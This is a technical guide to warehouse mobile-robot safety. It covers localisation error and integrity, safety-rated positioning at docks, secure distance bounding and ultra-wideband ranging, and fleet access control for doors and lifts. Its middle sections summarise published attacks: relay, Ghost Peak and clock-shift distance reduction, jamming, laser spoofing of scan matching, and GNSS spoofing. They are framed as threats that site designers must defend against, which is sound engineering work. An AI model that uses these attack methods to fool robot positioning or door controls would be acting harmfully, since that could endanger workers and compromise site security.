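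A company that builds a product on this platform can ask NVIDIA's inspection laboratory to check how it has integrated the components. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA also supplies the platform being inspected. The company must then take the laboratory's certificate to an independent body, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides whether to certify the final system. A buyer should ask for the independent body's certificate, check whether it covers muting at full speed, and then have the installation tested at the dock.

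### The draft revision of ISO 3691-4

ISO published a draft revision of the truck standard in June 2026, which would replace the 2023 edition. The comment period in Germany ended on 9 September, and the text may still change. BSI's *Industrial trucks. Safety requirements and verification* gives the draft's scope, which defines the trucks more narrowly than before. They must have at least three wheels and remain stable without power. The draft would cover trucks at any level of autonomy, from those that follow a wire to those that plan their own routes.

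The draft excludes hazards from "self-evolving behaviour or logic" and gives artificial intelligence as its example. It is unclear whether the exclusion covers a neural network that stops learning before delivery, since such a network does not change in use. A manufacturer that lets a learned detector mute a truck's sensors should assume that following the standard will not be enough, and justify the detector separately.

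The draft also excludes two subjects of the EU's Machinery Regulation: the supervisory function and protection against corruption of the control system. A manufacturer selling in Europe would need other evidence that it meets those requirements. Special requirements for adjustable guards that restrict access are excluded too. This probably refers to guards around moving parts of the truck, not to the gates of a fenced zone, but a site designer should check the final text before relying on it for either.

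## How a robot knows where it is, and how wrong it can be

A truck has to confirm that it is in the right place before it mutes its sensors at a dock or speeds up in an enclosed zone. Most trucks use localisation, the robot's own estimate of its position, which the task controller also needs for planning routes. The estimate is usually right to within centimetres but occasionally wrong by metres. This section covers accidental errors from sensors, maps and software, not forged signals.

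### Where the position comes from

Wheel odometry counts wheel turns and adds up the distance and direction travelled. It needs no equipment in the building, but every small wheel slip adds an error that stays in the total. *Deployment-Ready UWB Localization for Industrial Ground Robots with Automatic Anchor Calibration* (Raab, Delama and colleagues, 2026) reports that odometry alone was up to 13.9 metres and 56 degrees out on an autonomous forklift. On a commercial warehouse truck driving a different route, the error reached 2.9 metres.

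Scan matching corrects this drift. Staff first drive the truck around the building to make a map, and software then shifts and rotates each new laser scan until it fits the map. One common method, the particle filter, spreads many guesses of the truck's position over the map, scores each by how well the scan fits there, and concentrates on the best ones. Another, iterative closest point matching, starts from a single guess, pairs each scanned point with the nearest point on the map, moves the scan to close the gaps, and repeats. It is faster than a particle filter, but a poor first guess can lead to a wrong position.

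*Localizing semi-static objects in AMR applications* (Renz, Rose and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a delivery robot that had to locate a mock-up of a shuttle bus three or four metres away. A forklift lining up with a trailer faces much the same problem. In most runs, the team deliberately started with a guess that was off by about half a metre, 20 degrees or both. The particle filter took up to 20 seconds, with average errors of 4 centimetres in one direction and 9 in the other. Closest point matching took less than a second, but 25 of its 80 results were outliers. Its average error was about 5 centimetres in each direction without the outliers and more than 20 with them.

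When the robot's camera recognised printed tags on the bus, the errors were similar to the particle filter's, without outliers. But dirt or a small object can hide a tag, and from the furthest test position the result was about 25 centimetres off to one side. Codes on the floor are far more precise because the truck reads them from directly above. Pepperl+Fuchs' *Reliable Position Determination for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2023) gives an accuracy of 0.2 millimetres for a reader mounted up to 13 centimetres from the code.

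Ultra-wideband systems send short radio pulses between tags on the truck and anchors at known places in the building. The travel time of a pulse gives the distance to an anchor, and several distances give the truck's position. *Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations through Sensing and Localisation* (2025) describes centimetre-level precision as possible in optimal conditions. In a working warehouse, Raab and colleagues found constant errors of up to 1.19 metres in individual distances. Estimating and correcting these errors reduced the largest position error on an indoor route from 74 to 13 centimetres, though the team had calibrated the anchors on that route. On a longer route that included the yard, the largest error was 56 centimetres. *Robust simultaneous UWB-anchor calibration and robot localization for emergency situations* (2025) reports a typical error of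 24 centimetres and a maximum of 59 with radio alone.

Robots in yards can use satellite positioning. *Assessing Localization Technologies for Pedestrian Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested it in open, built-up and roofed areas and found that it could not measure the distance between a robot and a pedestrian to within a metre, even in the open. Receivers that use corrections from a nearby reference station can be accurate to centimetres, but buildings and dock canopies still block or reflect the signals.

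| Source | Usual error | Updates | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel odometry | 0.6 to 5 m on average over a test route | Typically dozens per second | Error grows with distance |
| Scan matching | 4 to 9 cm | About 10 per second | Settles on a similar-looking place |
| Tags seen by a camera | 3 to 9 cm | While a tag is in view | Dirt or an object hides the tag |
| Floor codes | 0.2 mm | While the reader is above a code | No position between codes |
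| Ultra-wideband radio | 13 to 24 cm | Up to 300 distances per second | Racks and machines block or reflect pulses |
| Satellites | More than 1 m without corrections | Typically 1 to 10 per second | Poor reception near buildings and under roofs |

Trucks usually combine several sources of position data, with odometry filling the gaps between corrections. Adding sensors doesn't always reduce the error. In Raab and colleagues' yard test, the average error was higher with three radio tags on the truck (17.5 centimetres) than with only the best-placed one (14.8 centimetres), probably because the tags gave conflicting distances.

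### Aisles that look alike

Warehouses are difficult for scan matching because the racks repeat. A scan taken in one aisle may fit five others equally well, and a robot that has just been switched on or pushed to a new place has no recent position to help it choose between them. *ShelfAware* (2025) reports 100 trials of this kind. One standard particle filter found the right place in 15 trials, and another did in 10. A method that also used the kinds of objects on the shelves succeeded in 97.

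In *Synchronize or Reveal*, Katter, Suilen and colleagues (2026) used software that reports every place the robot might be, whereas most systems report only one. They restarted the software at 512 positions in a simulated 36-by-56-metre warehouse. Of the 483 first reports they received, 30 did not include the robot's true position. The positions included many junctions, doorways and shelf bays, so this 6 per cent error rate is not an estimate for ordinary driving.

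A robot can resolve the ambiguity by moving. In one of Katter and colleagues' examples, a robot could be in any of six parallel aisles. It drives forward to the cross-corridor, turns left and drives forward again. If a wall blocks it, it must have started in the westernmost aisle. Otherwise, five possibilities remain and it has to keep moving. The team's software searches for sequences of moves that either reveal the robot's position or bring it to the same place from every possible start. In a version of the building with one doorway walled up, no sequence of moves could tell apart or bring together 828 pairs of positions. With the doorway open, there were no such pairs. A site designer could probably achieve the same effect more cheaply with a few reflectors or tags that make each aisle distinctive. While the robot searches, its protective field must not depend on its position.

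Cameras can also place a robot in the wrong part of the map. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) describes how images that look alike can produce these plausible but wrong positions, which may be brief but come at a critical moment. The probability a method reports is not a reliable warning of such errors. In one symmetrical building, the method in *Diffusion Based Robust LiDAR Place Recognition* (2025) assigned the most probability to two wrong rooms.

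### Accuracy and integrity

Accuracy describes the usual error. Integrity is how far a user can trust a position, and it includes a timely warning when the position is not fit for use. According to Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011), civil aviation tends to state accuracy as the error that 95 per cent of positions stay within, while integrity requirements cover between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent. If a truck's position is accurate to 10 centimetres 95 per cent of the time, the error in the other 5 per cent could be 11 centimetres or 11 metres.

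Aviation engineers use four terms to describe position error. The alert limit is the largest error that the task can tolerate, for example 40 centimetres at a dock. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit. Since a truck cannot measure its own error, software calculates a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds with no more than a stated probability. If the protection level rises above the alert limit, the system must declare the position unusable, even if the actual error is small. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay before this warning. With a delay of half a second, a truck moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 80 centimetres before the warning arrives.

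The simplest formula, which Maharmeh, Alsayed and Nashashibi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Integrity of Localization Systems*, take from satellite navigation, is

protection level = K × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and K depends on the permitted probability. Suppose σ is 5 centimetres and the error may exceed the bound on one side, such as the side towards an open aisle, once in ten million readings. If errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, K is 5.2 and the protection level is 26 centimetres. If the position is also 100 milliseconds old, a truck moving at 1.6 metres per second has travelled another 16 centimetres, so the margin has to be 42.

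### What the margin leaves out

The Gaussian assumption fails when scan matching picks the wrong aisle. For a σ of 5 centimetres, the curve gives an error of 3 metres a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Maharmeh and colleagues model such cases by mixing the ordinary error curve with a second one for outliers. If one reading in 10,000 matches the wrong aisle, the error exceeds 26 centimetres at least that often, which is 1,000 times more often than intended. Lengthening the margin doesn't help unless it reaches the next aisle.

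The reported σ can also be too small. Raab and colleagues divided the squared error by the variance that the software had calculated, a ratio that should average about 1. In the yard test it averaged 39 for their improved method and 858 for the older one. A ratio of 39 means that typical errors are about six times as large as reported. With a reported σ of 5 centimetres, the typical error would be about 31 centimetres, which is more than the protection level.

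The one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the bound applies to each reading, and a truck that updates its position ten times a second takes 36,000 readings an hour. If the readings' errors are independent, one exceeds the bound about every 280 hours, which is 36 times the maximum rate even for performance level a. In practice, errors last for many readings, so there are fewer separate episodes. An episode is dangerous only near a boundary where the truck's behaviour changes.

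If errors follow a Gaussian curve, raising K to 6.6 would reduce the rate to less than one in a million hours, as level d requires, and lengthen the protection level only from 26 to 33 centimetres. This reduction, by a factor of several thousand, depends on the curve still holding for errors so rare that nobody has measured how often they occur.

In *Safety-Critical LiDAR-Inertial Odometry With On-Manifold Deterministic Protection Level*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a fixed limit on each sensor's error instead of assuming the errors are Gaussian. They then calculate a region that must contain the robot if every sensor stays within its limit. In a long tunnel, a scan fixes the robot's sideways position but hardly constrains its position along the tunnel, so the software keeps the wider bound from its motion sensors in that direction. The true position was inside the calculated region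 throughout their experiments. This bound is more trustworthy, but the calculation starts from a scan match that has already converged close to the right place, so it does not cover a match to the wrong aisle.

Work on protection levels for navigation without satellites is still uncommon. Maharmeh and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the papers they surveyed concerned satellite navigation, and few of the others calculated a protection level.

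### Why ordinary localisation has no safety rating

Scan matching, like a learned detector, can fail even when every part is working, so engineers cannot derive its performance level from the failure rates of its parts. The software usually runs on an ordinary computer, often the one that plans the route.

The result also depends on a map that goes out of date. According to Design World, a robot can get lost if enough pallets and carts move over weeks or months and nobody redraws the map. Bosch Rexroth's localisation software, which the article describes, has robots record the changes they detect and sends an updated map to the whole fleet. This saves redrawing the map by hand, but a wrong update could cause position errors in every robot at once.

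SICK recommends considering the same laser scanner for safety and localisation, which can save manufacturers money. The scanner's stop signal has a safety rating, but the position that other software calculates from its measurements does not. Damage to a shared scanner can also affect the calculated position and the protective field at the same time.

A zone's boundary may be marked only by localisation. ISO's examples of an operating zone include areas "signalled by navigation systems", along with those marked by signs, paint or fences. Workers cannot see a boundary that exists only in the navigation system, and a truck that locates itself in the wrong zone will apply that zone's rules.

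### Reduced fields at a dock

A truck that slows from 1.6 to 0.3 metres per second at a dock can shorten its protective field from 1.60 to 0.11 metres, before allowances are added. If the truck selected the field by position alone and matched its scan to the wrong aisle, it might switch to the short field while still at full speed and hit a stationary person before the brakes began to act.

The safety layer prevents this if it also checks the measured wheel speed, as in ordinary field switching. But the truck would still be in the wrong place. If the dock also requires muting part of the field, the truck could creep along an open aisle, unable to detect a person in that part.

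Smaller errors matter at the edge of the dock area. If the risk assessment allows the short field only within 1 metre of the conveyor, and the protection level is 26 centimetres, the truck may switch to the short field only when its estimated distance from the conveyor is 74 centimetres or less. A delay in the position estimate does no harm on the way in, because the truck is closer than estimated. On the way out, the truck is further away than estimated, by 3 centimetres at 0.3 metres per second, so the long field has to return at an estimated 71 centimetres. At 1.6 metres per second, it would have to return at 58 centimetres.

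### Safety-rated position

A position used for muting must meet level d, but engineers can achieve this without making the whole localisation system safe. The truck keeps its long field by default and uses the short one only when it receives a safety-rated signal available only at the dock. If the signal is missing, the truck stops needlessly in front of the conveyor, which causes a delay but endangers nobody.

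One such signal comes from a coded strip on the floor. Pepperl+Fuchs sells a system in which each code on the strip contains two colours. The reader shines red and blue light on the code in turn, so one sensor gets two readings. The reader's software compares them, and a safety controller independently checks whether the result is plausible. The reader can see five codes at once, so it tolerates dirt and damage. Pepperl+Fuchs states that the reader and codes together are certified for performance level e.

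The rating covers only the position along the strip, not the angle of the truck. An angle error of 5 degrees shifts a fork tip that is 2 metres from the reader by 17 centimetres, so the angle matters for long loads. If the shape of the protective field depends on the angle, the designer needs another source for the angle. Reading the strip also cannot show whether an installer laid it in the right place, so a technician has to check the switching point with the truck itself.

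For outdoor machines such as port cranes, Industrial News' *Non-contact absolute positioning system* describes a steel rail with a pattern of cut-outs and two read heads. The system gives a position certified for level e along up to 314.5 metres of track, and can calculate a safe speed. Both products suit machines that follow a known line. A mobile robot that chooses its own route can use coded strips at docks and gates but depends on ordinary localisation elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues' method works without strips or rails, but it is research software without a safety certificate.

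Another solution is to compare two independent estimates of the robot's position, as the Pepperl+Fuchs floor transponder does. Satellite receivers use a related check, calculating the position from different subsets of satellites and comparing the results. According to Maharmeh and colleagues, the check needs at least five satellites and can usually handle only one faulty satellite.

The permitted difference between the two positions must be fairly large. If each has a σ of 5 centimetres, the difference between them has a σ of 7. At ten comparisons a second, a limit of 20 centimetres would cause about 170 false alarms an hour, while a limit of 35 would cause one roughly every two days. The comparison would easily detect a truck in the wrong aisle but could miss a drift of 20 centimetres. The comparison also works only if the sources fail separately. Two programs that match scans from the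 same scanner to the same outdated map may give the same wrong position.

A third option is a fixed sensor at the dock, such as a light barrier that the truck interrupts on arrival. It works even if the truck's map is wrong, but it has to distinguish the truck from a pallet or a person. The system also has to identify which truck has arrived. If it sent the permission by radio to the wrong truck, that truck could shorten its field in an open aisle. An infrared link with a range of a few centimetres avoids this, because only a truck at the dock can receive the signal.

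## Proving a robot's location when signals may be false

An infrared link with a range of a few centimetres is good evidence that a truck is at the dock, as long as nobody is trying to deceive the system. An attacker could place one device at the dock and another beside a truck on the other side of the building, then pass the infrared messages between them by radio. The dock's controller would receive correct replies from the distant truck. Encryption does not prevent this relay attack, because the attacker forwards the messages without reading or changing them.

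The false information can also come from the robot itself. An attacker who has taken over its task controller can make the software report any position and sign the report with the robot's genuine key. A site that grants robots access to doors, lifts or servers based on their location therefore needs location evidence that neither a relay nor the robot's own software can fake.

### Timing the reply

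No signal travels faster than light, so the time a robot takes to answer limits how far away it can be. The cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum used this fact in 1993 to design the first distance-bounding protocol, according to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015). The protocol has three stages when applied to a robot at a door.

1. The robot chooses a series of random secret bits and sends the door a commitment, a code that fixes these bits without revealing them.
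2. The door sends a random challenge bit. The robot replies at once with its next secret bit, unchanged if the challenge was 0 and flipped if it was 1. The door times the reply, and the two repeat this for each secret bit.
3. The robot reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange. The door checks the replies, the signature and the times.

The distance is

d = c × (t − p) ÷ 2

where c is the speed of light, t is the round-trip time and p is the time the robot needs to process the challenge. If t − p is 20 nanoseconds, the robot is 3 metres away. As with a laser scanner, an error of one nanosecond shifts the result by 15 centimetres.

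The door cannot measure the processing time p, so it must use an assumed value. If it allows 100 nanoseconds, an honest robot 3 metres away replies after 120 nanoseconds, but so does a dishonest robot 18 metres away with hardware fast enough to reply instantly. The processing time therefore has to be very short, so each reply is a single bit that takes almost no computation.

A relay can only make the robot look farther away. If the real robot is charging 60 metres from the door, the challenge and reply take at least 400 nanoseconds to make the round trip, and the attacker's equipment adds to the delay. To make the robot appear closer, the attacker's device at the door has to guess the reply and send it before the robot's answer arrives. Each guess is right half the time, so guessing correctly 20 times in a row works about once in a million attempts (2⁻²⁰). The attacker could instead send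 the robot guessed challenges in advance, but the robot would then sign a record that does not match the door's. A dishonest robot far from the door also has to guess to appear closer, because the correct reply depends on a challenge that has not reached it yet.

The protocol does not protect against collusion. A compromised robot could send its secret bits to an accomplice at the door. The accomplice would answer in time, and the robot could then sign the record from elsewhere. If the whole fleet runs the same software, the accomplice could be another compromised robot.

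### Nearness and distance

Distance bounding establishes that a robot is within a certain distance. This suits a door that should open only for a nearby robot. Keeping a robot away from people requires evidence that it is at least a certain distance away, and an attacker can fake this evidence by adding delay, which a dishonest robot can do simply by waiting before it replies.

To make two honest devices seem farther apart, an outsider has to distort the original signal so that the receiver misses it, then send a delayed copy. Singh, Leu and colleagues (2019), in *UWB-ED*, explain that this is easier than making the devices seem closer because the attacker does not have to predict anything. They considered no existing ranging system secure against this attack. Their method scatters pulses and gaps in a secret order, so that attempts to cancel the original signal leave traces. By their calculations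 and simulations, it can limit an attacker's chance of success to less than 0.016 per cent, but it still requires both devices to be honest.

Placing radio anchors on several sides of the robot also makes its location harder to fake. Suppose a robot is on the line between two anchors 20 metres apart, 8 metres from the first and 12 from the second. To make it appear 3 metres closer to the second anchor, an attacker must increase the first measured distance to 11 metres and reduce the second to 9. An attacker can easily increase a measured distance, but secure ranging should prevent them from reducing one.

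A site designer can sometimes establish that a truck is far from people by having it prove that it is near a fixed anchor. Suppose the people are outside a fenced zone, and the anchor is in the middle of the zone, 16 metres from the nearest opening. A truck that proves it is within 10 metres of the anchor must be at least 6 metres from the opening, so it may drive faster. If an attacker delays or blocks the signal, the proof fails and the truck stays slow. This method doesn't work for someone standing in front of the truck. A worker's radio tag can appear farther away than it is, so the truck's scanner must still trigger the protective stop.

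### Secure ultra-wideband ranging

Ultra-wideband radio suits distance measurement because its pulses last only about 2 nanoseconds. The IEEE 802.15.4z standard, published in 2020, adds a pulse sequence that two devices generate from a shared secret key. Outsiders cannot predict the sequence, so they cannot send it early.

This kind of ranging relies on both devices being honest, unlike the protocol of Brands and Chaum. Ranging chips typically take milliseconds to reply, and light travels hundreds of kilometres in that time, so the reply time must be known almost exactly. A chip that overstated its reply time by 100 nanoseconds would appear 15 metres closer. In *Secure Wi-Fi Ranging Today*, Antonijević, Etzlinger and colleagues (2026) call such falsification trivial in the similar Wi-Fi system, where the devices report their own timestamps. A robot's ranging chip and its key therefore have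 to be in a separate module that the task controller cannot reprogram.

Researchers have also used separate transmitters to make uncompromised chips measure false distances. In the most widely used mode of 802.15.4z, the pulses are so close together that their echoes overlap and the receiver often can't read them individually. Instead, it compares the whole signal with the expected sequence and looks for the earliest match, even a weak one, because a rack may have weakened the direct signal. In *Ghost Peak*, Leu, Camurati and colleagues (2021) transmitted interfering pulses that sometimes produced a false early match. With a device costing $65, they made chips 12 metres apart measure a distance of zero in up to 4 per cent of attempts. The attack worked on Apple chips, including when they were paired with NXP and Qorvo chips.

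Leu and colleagues describe a false acceptance rate of one in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, as typical for gates. A rate of 4 per cent is about 42,000 times higher. At ten measurements a second, a door that accepted a single reading would open to an attacker after 2.5 seconds on average. If the door required three short readings in a row and the errors were independent, the attacker would need almost half an hour, long enough for the door to register the failed attempts and raise an alarm.

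Luo, Kalkanli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Secure Ranging with IEEE 802.15.4z HRP UWB* that the fault lies in the receivers, not in the standard's secret sequence. They work for Apple, which has an interest in that conclusion, but they also describe a new attack on the older receiver design and advise against using it where security matters. Their improved receiver scores each pulse between −1 and +1 for how well it matches the expected pulse. An attacker who cannot predict the pulses will score zero on average. With 4,096 pulses, requiring a total score of 337 limits the chance of a false acceptance to 2⁻²⁰, whatever the attacker transmits.

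This proof is convincing for the design in the paper if the key stays secret, but it does not show that any chip on sale uses that design. The receiver also allows a margin of about 2.5 nanoseconds for the width of a pulse, so the measured distance can be about 75 centimetres too short.

Repeated readings do not help against an attack that works every time. In single-sided ranging, the door sends a message, the robot replies, and the door subtracts the robot's reply time from the round-trip time. Because the two clocks run at slightly different speeds, the door corrects the reply time using the frequency of the robot's signal. In *Time for Change*, Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun (2023) shifted this frequency to make the replying device's clock seem slow, so the other device subtracted too much. An apparent clock error of 40 parts per million over a reply time of 2 milliseconds shortens the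 measured distance by 12 metres. In tests with commercial chips, the measured distance fell from 10 metres to zero and stayed there. The attack also reduced a distance of 5 metres to zero when a wall or window separated the attacker from the replying device.

Double-sided ranging, in which the devices time exchanges in both directions, needs no such correction and resists this attack under the current standard. Phones use it by default, but some systems that track many tags use single-sided ranging because it is faster and saves power. A warehouse that adapts its tracking system to open doors may therefore be using the weaker mode, and should check before relying on the system.

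One aim of the successor, IEEE 802.15.4ab, is to improve what IEEE 802.15's *Task Group 4ab (TG4ab)* calls "high-integrity ranging". It can spread a message over several milliseconds to increase its range, but this gives clock errors more time to build up. Anliker and colleagues calculated that the 2023 draft would have let an attacker shorten measured distances by more than 90 metres, and they proposed a countermeasure. A later draft won 80 per cent approval and drew 386 comments in a ballot that closed in March 2026, according to IEEE 802's *WG15 SA Ballot Results (4ab, 4ac, 4ae, 6a)* (2026). IEEE's *P802.15.4ab PAR extension* (2025) gives December 2026 as the planned date for submitting the standard for final review.

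An attacker may be able to mislead the system without changing a measurement. *UWBAD* (2024) describes jamming the radio so that the system keeps using an outdated distance. If a robot has just left a door, the last reading may still place it one metre away. Each reading therefore needs an expiry time, such as half a second.

The anchors have to be trustworthy as well. *Trustworthiness for an Ultra-Wideband Localization Service* (2024) lists "evil anchors" as one threat to systems in which a robot calculates its own position. These anchors impersonate real ones and send false times.

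Wi-Fi may cost less because most warehouses already have it, but Antonijević and colleagues found few devices that support the protected ranging added by the 2023 amendment IEEE 802.11az. A development board that its maker described as fully compliant protected the messages but not the ranging signal. On networks that use the older WPA2 standard with a shared password, anyone who knows the password and records a device joining can calculate the keys and forge measurements.

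### False laser returns and satellite signals

An attacker can also cause a robot to calculate its own position incorrectly. The robot would then sign a false report even though its software was working correctly.

A laser scanner accepts light from any source that arrives at the right wavelength and time. An attacker can fire a laser at it to add false points to the scan, such as a wall that does not exist, or to hide real ones. In *SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025) used this to disrupt scan matching. They worked out which parts of the surroundings the matching depended on most, then placed the laser where it could interfere with the scan of those parts. In tests with a real ground vehicle, all three localisation programs tested developed errors of more than 4.2 metres, which in a warehouse could place a truck in the wrong aisle.

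The vehicle relied on laser data alone, whereas most warehouse trucks also use wheel odometry, which would reveal a sudden jump in position. The attack also needs a known route, which many guided vehicles follow. It affected about 80 degrees of the scanner's view, so it worked best in open areas where the useful features lay in one direction. Where walls surrounded the vehicle, the software had enough undisturbed points to find the right position.

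*D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) extends the attack to places with many features, so indoor sites may also be vulnerable. It also describes a defence that uses a robot's standard onboard sensors to detect the resulting position errors with over 90 per cent accuracy. That accuracy is useful for an alarm but far too low for a safety function. Both studies concern localisation and do not establish whether the attack would work on a safety-rated scanner, which has its own self-tests.

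Satellite positioning is easier to falsify because the receiver only picks up signals and doesn't send a challenge whose reply it could time. *Voting Scheme to Strengthen Localization Security in Randomly Deployed Wireless Sensor Networks* (2025) notes that civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and that forging them is fairly cheap. A yard truck that accepts forged signals may calculate that it is at gate 3 while it is still at gate 1. Galileo, the European system, now authenticates the data in some of its signals, but an attacker can still record and replay genuine signals with a delay.

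Comparing the positions of several vehicles does not always expose forged signals. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines attacks that shift a whole group of drones together, leaving the distances between them correct. If forged signals moved every truck's reported position in a yard 20 metres east, the distances measured between trucks would still match those positions. The remedy is an independent fixed reference. In a simulation with eight vehicles, a few with trusted positions were enough to recover the positions of the rest. In a yard, a radio anchor or a coded marker at each gate could serve as the reference.

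### Other evidence of presence

A site can also use equipment that it controls itself. The table compares the main options with secure ranging.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What the site has to trust | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | A vehicle of a certain appearance is in view | Camera, network and recognition software | A copied marking or a replayed recording |
| Floor sensor | Something heavy or metallic is at that spot | Sensor and wiring | Another vehicle or a suitable weight |
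| Short-range tag | The reader is exchanging messages with the tag | Tag, its key, its mounting and the reader | A relay, or moving the tag to another vehicle |
| Light barrier | Something is blocking the beam | Barrier and wiring | A person or a box |
| Signed position report | The holder of the robot's key sent this position | The robot's sensors, software and key | A compromised robot or false sensor signals |
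| Secure ranging | The chip with the key is no farther than a set distance | Chip, key and anchor | A weak receiver design, or removing the chip |

A compromised robot cannot alter what a light barrier or floor sensor detects, because the signal never passes through the robot. These devices are simple and cheap, but they can't identify the robot. A signature on a robot's position report identifies the sender and protects the message from tampering in transit, but the position is only as reliable as the robot that reports it.

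A relay can let a reader accept a short-range tag from beyond the usual few centimetres, unless the reader also times the replies. Without timing, reading a tag doesn't prove presence, although people often treat it as proof. A tag is still useful against honest mistakes, such as a truck stopping at the wrong door.

### A two-source check at a dock door

A dock door can combine secure ranging, which identifies the robot, with a floor sensor that the robot cannot influence. Suppose a truck in the loading bay stops with its ranging chip 1.5 metres from an anchor above the door, and a truck in the next bay would be 4 metres from the same anchor. The door's controller accepts the truck if two conditions hold at the same time:

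- A double-sided measurement less than half a second old puts the chip within 2 metres.
- The floor sensor, wired directly to the controller, detects a vehicle in the bay.

With a receiver like the one Luo and colleagues designed, a measured distance of 2 metres could actually be 2.75 metres. Leu and colleagues give the normal measurement error as 10 to 20 centimetres, which raises the total to about 3 metres. That distance still excludes the next bay. If either signal is missing, the door stays closed. Whether this truck may use the door is a separate decision.

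The two sources can both be correct but describe different vehicles. An unauthorised truck might occupy the bay while the authorised one waits beside it, within 2 metres of the anchor. Barriers that leave room for only one truck near the door would prevent this. The controller could also send the authorised truck a random pattern to flash with a lamp, and a camera could check that the vehicle in the bay is flashing it. This would show that the vehicle in the bay is the authorised truck, unless the authorised truck is compromised and passes the pattern to the one in the bay.

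Engineers can multiply the failure rates of two independent sources for accidental faults, but not for attacks, because someone who parks a vehicle on the floor sensor defeats it every time. The remaining protection is then only as good as the ranging. The floor sensor still helps because an attacker can't open the door by radio alone and has to bring a vehicle to the door, where cameras or staff may detect it.

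Other attacks defeat both sources at once. A thief could move the ranging module from an authorised truck to another truck, which would satisfy both conditions. The module should therefore erase its key when someone removes it. An attacker who takes over the door's controller does not need to falsify either signal, so the controller needs its own protection against tampering.

Jamming can keep the door closed but cannot open it. If this happens often, staff may wedge the door open to keep goods moving, which makes the check useless. For these failures, a site needs a manual procedure in which a worker goes to the bay, identifies the truck and opens the door for that truck only.

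## Fleet permissions, doors and lifts

After a door controller identifies a truck, the fleet manager determines whether the truck may go through. The fleet manager stores each robot's identity, current job and reserved floor areas, and the doors and lifts it may use. These records are on an ordinary server, and an outdated entry or a careless edit can make them wrong. A permission therefore shows only that the site has assigned a movement to a truck, not that the movement is safe.

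### Orders and zones

VDA 5050 is an interface that lets one fleet manager control trucks from several manufacturers. The German automotive and mechanical engineering associations, VDA and VDMA, developed it. Version 3.0, released in April 2026, is the first to account for robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026). *What is the VDA 5050?*, a page by IFL, the university institute that leads the technical work, lists version 3.0 as the current release.

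In VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), an order is a chain of points and the segments between them. The fleet manager releases the first part of the chain, and the truck must stop at the last released point unless another part follows. The fleet manager cannot take back a released part, because orders sent by radio can get lost and it must treat that part as already driven. It can cancel the whole order, but the cancellation can also get lost.

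The interface also defines ten kinds of zone, which are separate from the five safety zones in the truck standard. Trucks must stay out of a blocked zone, and if any part of a truck or its load enters one, the truck must stop and report an error. A truck needs permission to enter a release zone, even if its released route already runs through it. The truck sends a numbered request, and the fleet manager grants, queues or rejects it. If no answer arrives in time, the truck stays outside. A grant can have an expiry time, which the fleet manager may extend.

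VDA states that the document is not a safety standard and does not cover cybersecurity. The document lists communication with doors, gates and lifts among the fleet manager's duties but does not define the messages.

### Connecting doors and lifts

Companies that install robots typically build these connections case by case, according to *Interoperability Interest Group January 4, 2024*. Open-RMF, open-source software that began in 2018 as a Singapore project for hospital robots, offers a common method.

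OSRF's *Doors* describes two programs for each door. A door node translates commands for that model of door and reports the door's state. A supervisor receives requests from all the fleets and passes on only those that will not close the door on a robot or obstruct its task. If another program sends a command straight to the door node, the supervisor reverses it. OSRF's *Lifts (i.e. Elevators)* describes the same arrangement for lifts. The supervisor prevents one fleet from closing a door on another fleet's robot, but it might also reverse a command from a fire alarm system on the same network, so the alarm needs its own wiring to the door.

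*Lift and Doors Integration* describes the equipment at a library where Open-RMF controls five doors and a service lift. Before the lift switches to robot mode, it takes any passengers to their floors. It then ignores its buttons until the robot has finished. Staff can disable robot mode with a key switch. The lift's controller cannot send it to the basement, whatever floor the software requests. If the lift does not reach its floor within two minutes, it returns to manual mode. The *RMF Systems Engineering Handbook* estimates the cost of equipping another library at about $100,000, roughly 90 per cent less than the first installation.

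The software is still changing. The latest version listed in ROS's *Changelog for package rmf_fleet_adapter* (2025) is 2.10.1, from May 2025. In April 2026, the *Next Generation Open-RMF Roadmap* placed new interfaces for doors, lifts and shared reservations in the second of six development stages, without a firm date. Some lift manufacturers offer their own connections. According to The Robot Report, Otis's cloud service lets robots call a lift and notifies them when the lift is in emergency or service mode.

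### One truck through a fire door

Suppose a truck has to take a pallet from the warehouse through a fire door to a loading dock. The truck and its load are 3 metres long and 2 metres high, and the door is a shutter that closes from above. The fleet manager treats the doorway and the floor just beyond it as a release zone 7 metres long.

1. **Identity.** The truck proves with a secret key that it is truck 17. The fleet manager checks that truck 17 is in service and fits through the door with this load.
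2. **Job.** The fleet manager confirms that truck 17 has a current job on the other side. A genuine truck without such a job stays out.
3. **Location.** The door's controller uses secure ranging and a floor sensor to check that the truck is waiting at this door.
4. **Zone.** The truck requests the release zone. The fleet manager grants it for 30 seconds if no other truck has it and there is a free place at the dock.
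5. **Door.** The controller raises the shutter, and a switch at the top confirms that it is fully open.
6. **People.** The truck's scanner keeps checking the protective field. Nothing in the previous steps shortens or mutes it.
7. **Passage.** The truck drives through at 0.8 metres per second. Starting from a standstill, it needs about 13 seconds to cover the 7 metres of the zone and its own length.
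8. **Release.** The truck withdraws its request once its rear has left the zone. A sensor confirms that the doorway is empty. The fleet manager then has the shutter closed and can grant the zone to another truck.

The switch in step 5 is needed because a motor can fail or a shutter can jam after the controller has sent the command. ONVIF's *DoorControl Service Spec*, a specification for building access systems, likewise separates a door's logical state, such as "unlocked", from the reading of the contact sensor on the door. The library uses limit switches to confirm that a door has closed and the door's own controller to confirm that it has opened.

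### The access rule

The conditions for entering the zone can be written as a conjunction, in which ∧ means "and":

may enter = identity ∧ job ∧ location ∧ zone ∧ door open ∧ (now < expiry)

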